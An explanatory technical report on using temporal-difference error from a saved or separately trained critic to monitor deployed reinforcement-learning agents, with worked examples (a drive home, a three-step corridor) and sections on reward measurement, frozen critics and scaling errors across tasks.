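# Temporal-difference error as a surprise signal for monitoring deployed reinforcement-learning agents

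## Rewards, value predictions and the error between them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a robot's workspace or a road network. At each step, it reads the *state*, which is the situation as its inputs describe it, and picks an *action* using its *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number whose total over time the agent is trained to increase. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, such as points, distance covered or minutes saved, and it may be a poor one.

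Many agents also learn a *value function*, or critic, which predicts the rewards still to come if the agent keeps following its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and for about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after it. Some agents predict value from the state and the chosen action together, written Q(s,a).

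A correct value function has to agree with itself from one step to the next. The value of the present state should equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, is the amount by which a single step departs from this:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s the state it left and s′ the state it reached. δ is positive when the step went better than the value function predicted and negative when it went worse. Training algorithms use this error to correct the value function. After training, the same error can serve as a warning sign, which is the subject of this report.

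### A worked example

In the *Temporal-Difference Learning* chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) explain the error using the example of a drive home from work. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, reaches the car and finds it is raining, makes good time on the highway, then gets stuck behind a slow truck and arrives home after 43 minutes. In the table, the reward for each leg is minus the number of minutes it took, and γ is 1.

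| Leg | Reward | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office to car, where it is raining | −5 | −30 | −35 | −10 |
| Car to highway exit | −15 | −35 | −15 | +5 |
| Highway exit to a spot behind the truck | −10 | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Behind the truck to home street | −10 | −10 | −3 | −3 |
| Home street to front door | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The largest error comes at the car, before the driver has met any traffic. Only five minutes have passed, but the forecast for the whole trip has risen from 30 minutes to 40. So δ responds to a worse forecast as well as to rewards already received, and a monitor that tracks it can react before most of the loss has happened. This early warning depends on what the value function has learned. A value function with no input for rain would not predict the delay until the cars slowed down.

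The sign of the error depends on whether travel time is counted as positive or negative. Sutton and Barto count the minutes as positive numbers, which reverses the sign of every error in the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar example in which a driver runs into road construction, so the estimate rises from 30 minutes to 45 and the error is +15. But the guide also explains a positive error as an outcome better than expected. Both statements can be right, because the first is about travel time and the second is about rewards, but anyone reading a plot of δ has to know which one was used to compute it.

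### From learning rule to brain signal to replay

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave temporal-difference learning its first formal theory. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and at 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday to compare each forecast with the weather. On Tuesday, a temporal-difference learner already raises its estimate for days like Monday, because the later forecast rests on more information. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had adjusted its evaluation of one position by comparing it with the evaluation of the next, but nobody had studied this method on its own or proved that it converges.

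Nine years later, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the same quantity with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get a drop of juice. Early in training, the neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. When the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. These responses match the positive, zero and negative errors that the formula gives. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that later experiments replicated the finding across tasks, species and recording methods. They also describe dopamine neurons with different activity patterns. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational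 domains* found that dopamine is critical for learning about events that carry no reward. The biological signal is therefore broader than δ, but its breadth is not evidence of what a monitor computed from the formula will detect.

Many agents store past steps and train on them again, which is called experience replay. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul and colleagues (2015) proposed replaying the steps with the largest absolute error, |δ|, most often, as a stand-in for how much the agent could still learn from them. In the usual version, each stored step has a priority of |δ| plus a small constant, and the chance of drawing it is proportional to that priority raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 makes all steps equally likely. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to training language models.

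A step can have a large error because the value function is wrong, or because the outcome is random and no value function could have predicted it. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) argues that |δ| does not separate the two well enough. Confusing them wastes training time in a replay scheme, and in a monitor it raises an alarm whenever a random outcome turns out badly.

### Why a trained agent needs watching

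Training fits an agent to its training conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, Chalmers and Luczak (2022) point out that machine learning's best-known successes came in static settings such as games, whereas real environments keep changing.

Suppose a route planner has learned from a year of traffic, and the city then closes one lane of a bridge. If the planner's inputs are the time, the weather and the car's position, they don't reflect the closure. The planner keeps sending the car over the bridge and predicting a 15-minute crossing, but the crossing now takes 25 minutes. The policy has become a bad one without a crash or an error message. The record of δ does show the change, as a ten-minute shortfall every evening at the same place.

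This works only if someone can still measure the reward after deployment and the value function is *frozen*, meaning that nobody updates it any more. A value function that kept learning would adjust to the slower bridge within some weeks, and δ would fall back towards zero while the car still sat in the queue. Learning is meant to shrink the error, but here that would remove the evidence the monitor relies on.

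### What "surprise" means here

Several of the works above describe the TD error as surprise. Chalmers and Luczak call it a measure of the agent's surprise at its latest experience, and Schaul and colleagues put the word in quotation marks. In this sense, a step is surprising to the extent that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state differs from the value of the previous state. The TD error does not measure how unlikely the step was or how much training data supported the value prediction.

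Other definitions do include such things. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collect 18 of them and sort them into four categories. Their opening example is a person who draws the curtains on a street full of snow after a forecast of sun, and it can carry all four:

- *Prediction surprise* measures how far the snow departs from the forecast.
- *Change-point detection surprise* measures how much better the snow would fit a world in which the old regularities have stopped holding.
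- *Confidence-corrected surprise* also counts how sure the person was of sunshine.
- *Information gain surprise* measures how much the person's beliefs change afterwards, for instance their trust in the forecast.

The absolute TD error, |δ|, is a measure of prediction surprise called the unsigned reward prediction error. Modirshanechi and colleagues also show that it omits errors in predicting the next state. If an agent predicts both the next state and the reward plus discounted value it will bring, the sum of the absolute errors is |δ| plus the state prediction error. Detectors that use a learned model of the environment keep the state prediction error, and *Worth Remembering* (2026) mentions their use for detecting shifts at deployment.

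A surprising event can therefore produce no temporal-difference error. Niv and Schoenbaum (2008), in *Dialogues on prediction errors*, give an example. A drinker has learned that a certain label means red liquid in the glass and then good wine, worth 1, and that a pale, frothy liquid means a refreshing beer, also worth 1. One day the wine label appears and the pale liquid comes out, followed by beer. Anyone would notice the switch, but the label and the pale liquid both have value 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 at the moment of pouring (with γ = 1) and δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the first sip. The value function predicts how much reward is coming but doesn't predict which drink will provide it.

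Real rewards are noisier than this, so single steps will have some error whatever happens. On average, though, an event that leaves expected reward unchanged does not change the mean of δ, provided the value function is accurate for the new situation. If a delivery robot earns reward only for parcels delivered, and the pavement fills with children it can steer between without losing time, the mean of δ stays the same and gives the monitor no sign of the children.

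### Surprise is not novelty

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue for distinguishing surprise from novelty because the two need different machinery, though everyday speech and much of the research literature conflate them. An observation is novel if nothing close enough to it is in memory, so detecting novelty requires searching a store of past experience. Surprise requires a predictor, and occurs when an event differs from the predictor's expectation, which is usually about a particular moment.

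Familiar things can be surprising. For example, a driver who has encountered a locked car door hundreds of times can still be surprised by one if they thought the key fob had just unlocked it.

Novelty may not always bring surprise. Barto and colleagues think that it often does, and perhaps always, because an agent that constantly predicts what it will perceive next could not have predicted something it had never met. But a value function predicts only one number, not what the agent will perceive. If a robot enters a hallway with wallpaper unlike any in its training data, and the critic gives the hallway about the right value, δ stays near zero.

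A TD monitor therefore detects different things from an *out-of-distribution* detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. The out-of-distribution detector would flag the new wallpaper but miss the slow bridge, where every input is familiar and only the outcome has changed.

### One-off anomalies and lasting changes

A monitor also needs to distinguish bad luck from a lasting change, and the drive home illustrates both. Sutton and Barto remark that the slow truck was probably just an unlucky break, and that a learner should not revise its estimates much because of it. In an exercise, they then suppose that the driver's office moves to a new building with a new parking lot but the same entrance to the highway. The old predictions for the first part of the trip are now wrong, while those from the highway onwards are as good as before. With a frozen value function, the truck produces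 an error once, whereas the move produces errors every evening, all on the legs before the highway.

The size of a single error does not show whether the environment has changed or the agent has had ordinary bad luck. Chalmers and Luczak tested their agents on a simulated slot machine with seven arms, where each pull returns +1 or −1 and the best arm wins nine times in ten. Every 100 steps the odds rotate, and the best arm becomes the worst. Suppose someone freezes a correct value function just before a rotation. The best arm then has a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and since every pull is complete in itself, δ is r − 0.8. A win gives an error of +0.2 and a loss gives −1.8. Before the rotation, there are on average nine wins for every loss, so the mean error is zero. After the rotation, losses are much more frequent, but each still gives an error of −1.8. Under the old odds, the chance that three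 given pulls would all lose was only one in a thousand.

Modirshanechi and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Detecting an abrupt change requires comparing how probable an observation is under current beliefs with how probable it would be if things had changed. Their *Bayes Factor surprise* is the ratio of these two probabilities. The TD error doesn't include this comparison, so the monitor's designer has to add it, normally by looking at many errors together.

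*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) examined the signed TD error of a trained drone navigation agent during a simulated attack that fed it false satellite-positioning signals. The errors at individual steps overlapped heavily with those in normal flight, but their average over a whole flight shifted visibly downwards. The paper presents this as a sign that the signal has potential, but does not offer a working detector. That is a fair reading, because the average is available only after the flight ends.

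## Computing the error in a running agent

To compute δ, a monitor needs the state the agent left, the state it reached, the reward in between, the discount factor, and a value function for the running policy. The states and the discount factor are usually easy to get, but the reward and the value function often aren't, because a trained policy can pick actions without them.

### Keeping a critic after training

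Many agents are trained with an actor-critic algorithm such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains two networks together, the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic). Developers can discard the critic after training, so the simplest way to prepare for monitoring is to save it. *DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani et al., 2023) does this for a PPO policy that routes packets through a network of moving radios. Each radio runs the saved critic alongside the policy and computes its own errors.

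A saved critic may still be unusable. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that simulators expose quantities a physical robot can't measure directly, such as contact forces, and that a critic may use them in training even when the actor doesn't. The field calls these inputs privileged information. *Learning to Recover* (2025), which trains fallen robots to get up, gives its critic collision states that exist only in the simulator. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), on legged robots, also gives its critic inputs that are available only in training. To monitor robots like these, a team has to train another critic on the inputs the real robot has. The policy can stay as it is, since the new critic only has to predict the rewards this policy earns.

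Language models often have no critic. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the open-source community largely gave up critics after the DeepSeek-R1 model showed strong reasoning with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value function. Developers said that dropping the critic saved memory and simplified the code, and that value estimates were unreliable.

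Interest in critics has since revived. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that critics helped when compute was limited, but that the benefit shrank as compute increased. If that holds generally, models trained with the most compute are the least likely to come with a critic. In the mathematics runs, the critic also received the reference answer and a solution, which aren't available when a user asks a new question.

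A model that wasn't trained as a critic can also supply values. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compute TD errors for a search agent this way. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model scores the probability of the correct answer given the transcript so far. They define the gap as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant, and the value as the log of the ratio of the initial gap to the current one. A tool call that halves the gap has a TD error of log 2, about 0.69. This method also needs the correct answer, so after training it would work on test questions but not on live ones. Small value predictors attached to the model look more practical. *VETTA* (2026) describes one, POISE, which fits lightweight probes to the actor's internal representations. The model computes those representations anyway, so a probe could keep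 running after deployment.

Robots that learn by imitating people may have neither a critic nor a reward. In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a value function to the same human demonstrations used to train the policy, then kept it fixed while the robot worked. They withheld the arm's position readings from the value function so that its predictions would depend on the camera images and not simply on the gripper's position.

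Many more separately trained value models for robots have appeared since then, but their quality is uneven. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them on 35 manipulation tasks. Even models that estimated progress well had trouble detecting that a robot had recovered from an error, and they gave inconsistent values across different valid ways of doing a task. In one failure case, the predicted value rose while the recording played backwards. A monitor that used such a model would compute a positive error while the robot was undoing the task.

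### Measuring the reward after deployment

Simulators compute the reward in code, but outside a simulator someone has to measure it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, describe a plant-watering robot that learns from its owner's feedback or from moisture sensors. The owner is sometimes away, however, and a sensor for every plant may cost too much. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that in other settings the agent can observe rewards only in areas with the right instruments. A monitor then has gaps in its record for the areas without them.

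One remedy is to choose a measurable reward before training. Yahja and colleagues originally trained their routing policy with a reward for every radio along a successful route, which no single radio could observe. They changed the reward so that each radio could calculate it from the acknowledgements it received. A radio now receives a positive reward when exactly one neighbour acknowledges a packet, a penalty when none or several do, and a bonus when the packet reaches its destination. One drawback is that the policy trains on a narrower goal. Another is that problems with measuring the reward can also affect the monitor's signal. In one test, a jammer near the sending radio kept that radio from decoding acknowledgements, so its measured reward could fall even if the packet had arrived.

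Du and colleagues used a reward that does not have to be measured. It is −1 for every step until the task is done, and γ is 1, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining. Suppose the value function predicts 60 more steps, and 20 steps later it predicts 55. The error over those 20 steps is −20 − 55 + 60 = −15, which means the robot has fallen 15 steps behind the first prediction. All the evidence of failure comes from the value function's estimates from the scene, so the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found matter most for monitors of this type.

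A learned model can also predict the missing reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used one to train the watering robot, and it worked better than either counting unseen rewards as zero or ignoring those steps. They also found that such models can extrapolate wrongly to places where nobody ever observed the reward. Using one in a monitor has a further problem, because a model of the old reward will keep predicting it after the real reward has changed.

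The reward term in the temporal-difference error doesn't have to be the task reward. In *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, White (2015) trained value functions whose "reward" was a sensor reading that the robot can always measure, such as the current drawn from its battery. But the error then shows changes in power consumption, and the robot may fail at its task without such a change.

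### A three-step corridor

A small example makes it possible to check all the arithmetic by hand. A robot walks down a corridor through positions A, B and C, and then out of a door. The three steps have rewards 0, 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9. Its policy is always to walk forward. The value of C is therefore 10, the value of B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of A is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The value after the door is 0, because the episode is over. On a normal run, every TD error is zero:

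- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0
- B to C: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- C to the door: 10 + 0 − 10 = 0

If the final reward is only 5, the last error is 5 + 0 − 10 = −5. If the robot instead slips at C and slides back to A, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 10 = −2.71. If it turns round at B and walks back to A, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

In the last case, the robot moves normally, but a faulty sensor reports C when the robot is at B. The first error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = +0.9, because the robot appears to have jumped ahead. The next is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, because the robot then appears to have stayed at C for a step.

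The table compares these TD errors with two alternatives, reward minus value and return minus value. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards the robot actually received. After the slip and after the turn, the robot walks the corridor again and finishes normally.

| Event | TD error | Reward minus value | Return minus value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0, 0, 0 | −8.1, −9, 0 | 0 |
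| Final reward halved | 0, 0, −5 | −8.1, −9, −5 | −4.05 |
| Slip from C to A | −2.71 at the slip | −10 at the slip | −2.20 |
| Turn from B back to A | −1.71 at the turn | −9 at the turn | −1.54 |
| B misread as C | +0.9, −1, 0 | −8.1, −10, 0 | 0 |

In the corridor, a monitor can compute the errors for three of the four faults from the values alone, because those faults happen on steps where the reward is known to be 0. Only the halved reward requires a measurement at the door. If a reward model fills in the usual 10, the error is 0 and the monitor misses the fault. If the software counts a missing reward as 0, every perfect run ends with an error of −10. When the reward at the door is missing, it is better to leave that step out of the record.

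Some mistakes in the monitor's code produce errors just as large. If the monitor treats A as the next state when an episode ends and the robot restarts there, it computes an error of 10 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 10 = +7.29 at the end of every episode. If γ is mistakenly set to 1, the normal steps from A and B give errors of +0.9 and +1. Rewards also need the same units as in training. If the training code divided rewards by ten, the critic predicts 1 at C, and a raw reward of 10 gives an error of +9.

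The sign needs checking too. Yahja and colleagues compute their monitoring signal as the value minus the reward minus the discounted next value, so the error is positive when a step goes worse than expected. Running the finished monitor on ordinary recorded episodes exposes most of these mistakes.

### Why reward minus value is usually wrong

It is tempting to compare the reward with the value directly, as r − V(s). But V(s) is a forecast of all the rewards to come, and r is only the next one. The definition of δ gives

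r − V(s) = δ − γV(s′)

so the two agree only when γV(s′) is zero. That is the case at the last step of an episode, or when γ is 0 and later rewards don't count. It was also the case for the slot machine in the previous section, where each pull was complete in itself.

Everywhere else, the shortcut counts future reward as missing. On the normal run in the corridor, it gives −8.1 and −9, although nothing is wrong. Subtracting the shortcut's usual result for each position doesn't fix this. At B, the shortcut gives −9 whether the robot walks on or turns back, because the two moves differ only in the state that follows, which the shortcut leaves out.

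### One step, several steps or the whole episode

A monitor can also wait longer before it compares forecast and outcome. Number the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let δ₀ be the error on the step from s₀ to s₁. Multiply each error by the discount for its delay:

- δ₀ = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)
- γδ₁ = γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)
- γ²δ₂ = γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂)

When these lines are added, γV(s₁) and γ²V(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel. What remains is

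δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃) − V(s₀)

This is the three-step error, which compares the forecast at s₀ with three real rewards and a new forecast at s₃. The same cancellation works for any number of steps, even if the value function is wrong. If the sum runs to the end of the episode, the last value is zero and the right-hand side is the return minus the initial value.

This holds in the corridor example. The slip happens two steps after the start, so it contributes 0.81 × −2.71 = −2.20 to the episode's total. The misread sensor contributes 0.9 + 0.9 × −1 = 0, so a monitor that checks only whole episodes would never detect it.

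Longer comparisons, however, depend less on whether the critic is right about the states in between, because each real reward replaces part of its forecast. Du and colleagues also favor comparing states several steps apart because, when a robot makes a mistake and ends up in a situation unlike its training data, the value of the current state may be unreliable, but the value from before the mistake is probably still reliable. In their example run, a plastic lime slipped out of the gripper three times, and the multi-step error fell below zero a few frames after each slip. The robot used this signal to decide when to abandon a failing attempt and try again, which worked better than retrying on a fixed timer.

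Measuring error against observed returns, rather than the critic's forecasts, adds noise and delay. Wei and colleagues describe the same trade-off in training, where relying more on the critic's forecasts typically lowers variance but adds the critic's own errors. White tested predictions on a robot by following one policy for 50 steps and adding up the discounted readings, and these tests took about half of a 6.7-hour run. A prediction with a time scale of eight seconds would have needed at least 90 seconds per test, whereas an estimate built from TD errors can change at every step.

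Comparing the return with the initial value also discounts late events heavily. With γ = 0.99, an error 500 steps into an episode has a weight of less than 0.01.

PPO code often already computes a mixture through *generalised advantage estimation*, which adds up the TD errors from the current step onward with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the result is the one-step error, and at λ = 1 it is the return minus the value. Yahja and colleagues trained with λ = 0 so that training would use the same quantity as their monitor.

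No choice of window guarantees that the error falls on the step that caused the problem. In the search agent that Tao and colleagues trained, a search may only list links, and the correct answer becomes more probable when the agent opens one. The one-step error then credits opening the link rather than the search. Tao and colleagues therefore average the errors over several following steps when they reward an action.

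Storing the one-step errors is the sensible choice for a monitor, because they can be summed later over any window but can't be recovered from a total.

### Why the errors should average zero

By definition, a correct value function satisfies V(s) = E[r + γV(s′) | s], where E[… | s] is the average over everything that can happen from state s under the running policy. Subtracting V(s) from both sides gives

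E[δ | s] = 0

Researchers call this average the Bellman error. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) describes checking that it is near zero as a standard test of a learned value function. Individual errors can still be large, as long as the positive and negative ones balance out.

Successive errors are also uncorrelated if the state is *Markov*, which means that it contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. When the agent reaches s₁, the error δ₀ is already known, because it depends only on s₀, r₁ and s₁. Since s₁ contains everything relevant, knowing δ₀ doesn't change the forecast for the next step, and δ₁ still averages zero. The product δ₀δ₁ therefore averages zero too, and since both errors have mean zero, they are uncorrelated. The same argument works for any pair of steps. Raw rewards can be correlated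 even when the state is Markov, which makes them harder to monitor.

The sizes of successive errors may be correlated even when the errors themselves are not. A robot on ice, for example, can have a run of large positive and negative errors that are uncorrelated with each other.

This property makes it possible to predict how noisy a sum of errors will be. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) proves that with the true value function, the products of different errors have an expected value of zero. The variance of the ordinary return is then the expected value of δ₀² + γ²δ₁² + γ⁴δ₂² + …. The paper also proves that with an imperfect critic, the one-step form of this equation is off by at most 3ε if the squared error of the critic's values and a related covariance term are both at most ε.

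Real critics break the assumptions in several ways. For example, a critic with no input for rain will overestimate the value on every leg of a wet drive, producing a run of negative errors even though the environment hasn't changed. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models such correlation by giving all errors the same variance and every pair the same correlation. With γ close to 1, the sum of ten errors has about ten times the variance of one error if they are uncorrelated, and about 19 times if each pair has a correlation of 0.1. A monitor that assumes no correlation would therefore greatly underestimate the noise.

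A critic can also be wrong by a steady amount in some states. Yahja and colleagues point out that the temporal-difference error need not converge to zero in training, so they compare live errors with those from normal operation rather than with zero. The value function also stops being correct if the policy changes. If a team trains with random exploratory actions and switches them off for deployment, the critic still estimates values for the exploring policy, and the average error may differ from zero even in a system that is working normally. Data on normal operation should therefore come from the policy exactly as deployed.

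Comparing a critic's predictions with actual returns is a safer way to choose between critics than picking the one with the smallest TD errors, because when outcomes are random, a wrong value function can produce smaller errors than a correct one. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) gives an example where the correct parameter is 0, but the average squared TD error is smallest at −1.5.

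Fast control loops make the noise worse. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* shows that, in systems with continuous random motion, as time steps get shorter, randomness comes to contribute far more to the average squared error than a wrong value function does. A robot that computes δ hundreds of times a second will need to combine many errors to detect a wrong value function.

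### The agent's choice and the environment's response

So far the averages have covered all the actions the policy might take. Now fix the action a. The average of r + γV(s′) after taking a in state s is, by definition, the value of that action, Q(s,a). So with a V critic,

E[δ | s, a] = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which it is better or worse than what the policy does on average. A V critic's error therefore contains two parts:

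δ = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the choice. The second bracket is the difference between what the choice normally leads to and what it led to this time. When the robot turns back at B, all of the −1.71 is in the first bracket, because turning back leads to A, as it normally does. When the robot slips at C, all of the −2.71 is in the second bracket, because the robot made the right choice.

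A Q critic measures error from the value of the action the agent has already chosen, so the error doesn't include the first bracket. Turning back at B has a value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The robot then arrives at A, where walking forward has a value of 8.1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0. An accurate Q critic gives no error for a bad action with its normal consequences, but it gives −2.71 for the slip, the same as the V critic.

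The error also depends on how the software values the next state. Some algorithms use the action the agent actually takes there, and others use the best action or the policy's average. On the step from A to B, just before the robot turns back, using the actual next action gives an error of 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. This error reflects the bad choice one step early and discounted once. With the best action or the average under the forward-walking policy, the error is 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. One monitor can therefore detect a bad choice that another with the same Q critic misses.

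The better critic depends on what the operator wants to detect. The error from a V critic responds to both bad decisions and changes in the environment. The error from a Q critic, computed with the policy's average value for the next state, responds only to the environment. If the agent has a Q critic and few possible actions, the monitor can measure both effects by computing the two bracketed terms separately, because V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's action probabilities.

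This works only if Q is accurate for the action being evaluated. If a robot always walked forward in training, its Q value for turning back is a guess. Q may be least accurate for the actions that most need monitoring.

### Frozen critics and critics that keep learning

As with the slow bridge in the previous section, a lasting change causes a persistent error only if the critic is frozen. White nevertheless built a detector for critics that keep learning. It divides a moving average of δ by the standard deviation of δ and takes the absolute value. The moving average's step size is ten times the critic's learning rate, so the detector can react to a change before the critic adapts.

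White tested it on a small wheeled robot that was learning to predict how long it would take to bump into something if it drove forward, and how much battery current it would draw if it turned on the spot. When White put a five-pound weight on the robot, the signal for battery current rose sharply, while the signal for bumping barely changed. In response, the robot's program turned it on the spot until the critic had learned the new level. After a second, shorter spike, the robot went back to its routine with the weight still on board.

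That worked for White, who used the signal to direct the robot's learning, but the alarm ends too soon for an operator who wants to know whether the robot is overloaded. A learning critic can also adapt to a slow drift without raising any alarm.

Freezing the critic also lets an operator compare this month's errors with last month's, because the same critic produced both. The normal data used to set the alarm stays relevant. And a frozen critic can't gradually learn to treat a broken sensor's readings as normal.

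But there are good reasons to let the critic keep learning after deployment. When an operator fits a heavier battery on purpose, a frozen critic produces errors until someone retrains it. A critic trained in a simulator may be wrong about the physical robot from the start, and some learning on the real machine would correct that. If the policy itself keeps learning, a frozen critic soon describes an old policy, and errors appear because the agent has improved. Computing power is not much of an obstacle for small critics. White ran both predictions on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, within the robot's 30-millisecond cycle.

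For a policy that no longer changes, a frozen critic is the better default. The team can let the critic learn on the real machine during a supervised trial, then freeze it and record normal data with the frozen version. They repeat this procedure after an intended change, such as the heavier battery. A second critic can keep learning alongside the frozen one. If their values move apart while the policy stays the same, the difference gives an estimate of how much the expected rewards have shifted since the freeze.

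## Putting errors from different tasks on one scale

A TD error has the same units as the reward, so its size depends on how the designers chose to count. Suppose a team multiplies every reward by ten and retrains the critic. All the values become ten times larger, and the new error is

10r + γ × 10V(s′) − 10V(s) = 10δ

The agent behaves as before, but an alarm set at |δ| > 5 now fires for any event that used to give an error above 0.5.

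Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the TD errors in a task that never ends, because every value rises by c/(1 − γ) and the changes cancel: c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0. In a task with episodes, the changes don't fully cancel. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Return-based Scaling* that the critic then also has to predict how long the episode will last, so an episode that runs longer or shorter than predicted produces additional errors.

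Real tasks differ by much more than a factor of ten. In the Atari video games, a standard test for researchers, the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Schaul and colleagues trained an agent on 57 of these games and recorded the average training loss, which grows with the square of the TD error. The loss was below 0.01 in a few games and above 10,000 in a few others, so typical errors differed by a factor of about a thousand or more, which is too much for one raw threshold to work in every game.

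### The largest error a task allows

The simplest common scale is the *reward range*, r_max − r_min, the largest possible reward minus the smallest. To see how large an error can get relative to this range, start with the values. The best possible future pays r_max at every step, which is worth r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … = r_max/(1 − γ). The worst is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The largest positive error therefore comes from a step that leaves a state with the worst value, pays r_max and reaches a state with the best value:

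δ = r_max + γr_max/(1 − γ) − r_min/(1 − γ)

The first two terms add up to r_max/(1 − γ). The largest negative error is the mirror image, so

|δ| ≤ (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

This holds only while the critic's values stay within their feasible range. A neural network can output a value outside that range. If an error exceeds the bound, either the network has done so, a reward has left its own range, or the code has a bug.

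The bound on the error needs a correction for tasks with episodes that end. Suppose rewards lie between 5 and 10 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is (10 − 5)/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If an episode ends unexpectedly with a reward of 5 in a state worth 100, the error is 5 + 0 − 100 = −95. The bound fails because the value after the end is 0, as if the agent received zero reward forever, and 0 lies outside the reward range. Extending the range to include 0 gives a valid bound of 100.

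An error divided by the bound always lies between −1 and 1. An error divided by the reward range can have a magnitude as large as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This is because the reward range is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step, while the bound is the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted returns.

Whether a monitor should divide by the reward range or by the bound depends on where its errors come from. Suppose a fault lowers every reward by d from now on. If the critic's inputs don't reflect the fault, as with the slow bridge, each step gives an error of −d whatever the discount factor. Dividing by the range gives −d/(r_max − r_min) for every agent, but dividing by the bound gives a value ten times smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9. If the inputs do reflect the fault, the critic lowers its forecast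 at once, and the error is a single jump of −γd/(1 − γ). Divided by the range, this jump is 11 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, but divided by the bound, it is nearly the same for both.

The reward range is the better default because an operator most needs the monitor when there is a shortfall that the critic can't foresee. The bound also tends to be very loose. Schaul and colleagues object to dividing by 1/(1 − γ) because the largest possible error grows with the horizon, while typical errors are often much smaller. In the corridor from the previous section, the bound is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, as if the robot could collect 10 at every step, but it does so only once. Halving the final reward gives an error of −5, which is half the reward range but only a twentieth of the bound.

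### Two tasks with the same normalised error

Task A has γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1. Task B has γ = 0.99 and rewards between −100 and 100. A monitor records an error of 0.5 in A and 100 in B.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.5 | 100 |
| Reward range | 1 | 200 |
| Error ÷ range | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest possible error | 10 | 20,000 |
| Error ÷ largest possible | 0.05 | 0.005 |
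| Usual spread (standard deviation) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Error in standard deviations | 50 | 1 |

The two errors are equally large relative to each task's range, but the last row shows that the error in A is much more unusual. If each step in B gives an error of +100 or −100 with equal probability, an error of +100 occurs on half of all steps. In A, an error of 0.5 is 50 times the usual spread and probably warrants an alarm.

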